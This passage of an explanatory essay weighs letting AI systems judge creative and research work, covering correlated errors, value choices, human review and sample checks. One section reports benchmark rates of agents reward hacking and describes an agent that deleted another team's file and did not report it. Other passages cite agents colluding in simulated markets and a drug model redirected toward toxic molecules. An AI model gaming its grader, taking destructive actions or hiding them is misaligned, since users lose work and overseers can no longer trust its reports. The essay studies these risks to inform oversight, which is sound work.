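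This is a strong argument for using AI to look for errors, but a weaker one for using it to choose which ideas to pursue. Researchers can test error-finding by planting an error and counting who finds it, but they usually can't know in advance which idea will prove most valuable.

### The case for restraint

Many firms may use the same few models, so they could make the same mistakes. Suppose an excellent novel has a 40% chance of rejection at each of ten publishers. If the publishers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject it is about 1 in 10,000. If all ten rely on the same AI reader, the chance is 40%. Editors' tastes overlap too, so the real difference is smaller, but an author can still hope that the next editor has different taste.

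Adding more AI judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. If nine judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. With the same 30% error rate, two independent judges who break ties with a coin toss are no more accurate than one.

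When people disagree about values, there is reason to limit what they leave to AI, even if it makes no errors. Lyu and colleagues found that each of the six models they tested judged creativity by a different set of standards. A museum or arts funder that picks a model as its judge is therefore picking a set of values, probably without discussing them. It could write its own criteria for the model to follow, but people would then be making the most important judgment themselves.

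Accountability is a weaker objection. Unlike an editor, an AI agent has no reputation to lose if it accepts bad work. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that a measured error rate is a better reason for trust than reputation, though they still hold a person or an institution responsible for acting on an AI's review. Whoever is responsible doesn't have to read every item. A food company is responsible for every tin it sells, but tests only a sample and stops production if too many fail.

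### Agents that satisfy the grader

An agent can also get a good score without doing what its user wanted, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

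GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. It also cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

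These rates may not carry over to choosing stories or products, but they show that a firm's choice of model matters a great deal. Even a low rate can cause trouble when the firm keeps only the highest-scoring result. At a rate of 0.8%, about eight in 1,000 attempts would involve cheating. Because cheating raises the score, those eight could rank highest, and the firm would then choose one of them.

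A grader can also be wrong when no one intends to cheat. Some of Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a program to calculate guaranteed limits on the answers to 289 standard optimization problems, and reported success on 269. The researchers relied on other agents to look for errors, and one later found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, a new run succeeded on 203.

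Telling agents to behave well may not be enough. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. For a firm, this suggests keeping the final test where the agents can't reach it, as well as telling them not to tamper with it.

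### Does human approval work when reviewers can't keep up?

Requiring a person to approve every item doesn't work. Someone with 1,000 ideas to review in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to notice a spelling mistake but not to work out whether a factory could make the product. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a signature looks the same whether or not the person has read the work. If people's careers depended on how much they reviewed, many would approve work they hadn't read.

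Some evidence suggests that people check AI's work less strictly than other people's work. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) cites research in which AI agents wrote more redundant code than human developers, yet reviewers were less critical of the agents' changes. If reviewers of creative work behave the same way, adding a human approval step could make a process much less safe than it appears.

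Human approval works better when people have fewer decisions to make. Computers can rerun calculations and verify proofs, and AI agents from a different company can look for errors in the rest. People can then concentrate on decisions that would be expensive or hard to reverse. Some software teams already have a person review only the changes the team considers risky.

For everything else, Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of what the AI has accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the check whenever the model changes. If 5% of the accepted items contain a serious error, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking a sample takes much less work than reading everything, but it won't reveal excellent ideas that the AI rejected, and it doesn't help if the experts disagree about what counts as an error.

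A low error rate also doesn't mean a result is safe to release. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a drug-discovery model that people redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it proposed tens of thousands of them, including known nerve agents. Many of these would have passed a check for accuracy, so someone has to decide separately whether the AI should do such work.

Leaving creative decisions to AI depends on having people who can still recognize good work. Computing time may produce more results per dollar than a junior researcher, so a laboratory that considers only this year's output will be tempted to hire fewer junior researchers. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue for training more people, because a field that loses its experts can't quickly replace them when something goes wrong. They admit they can't yet say what jobs those people will do.
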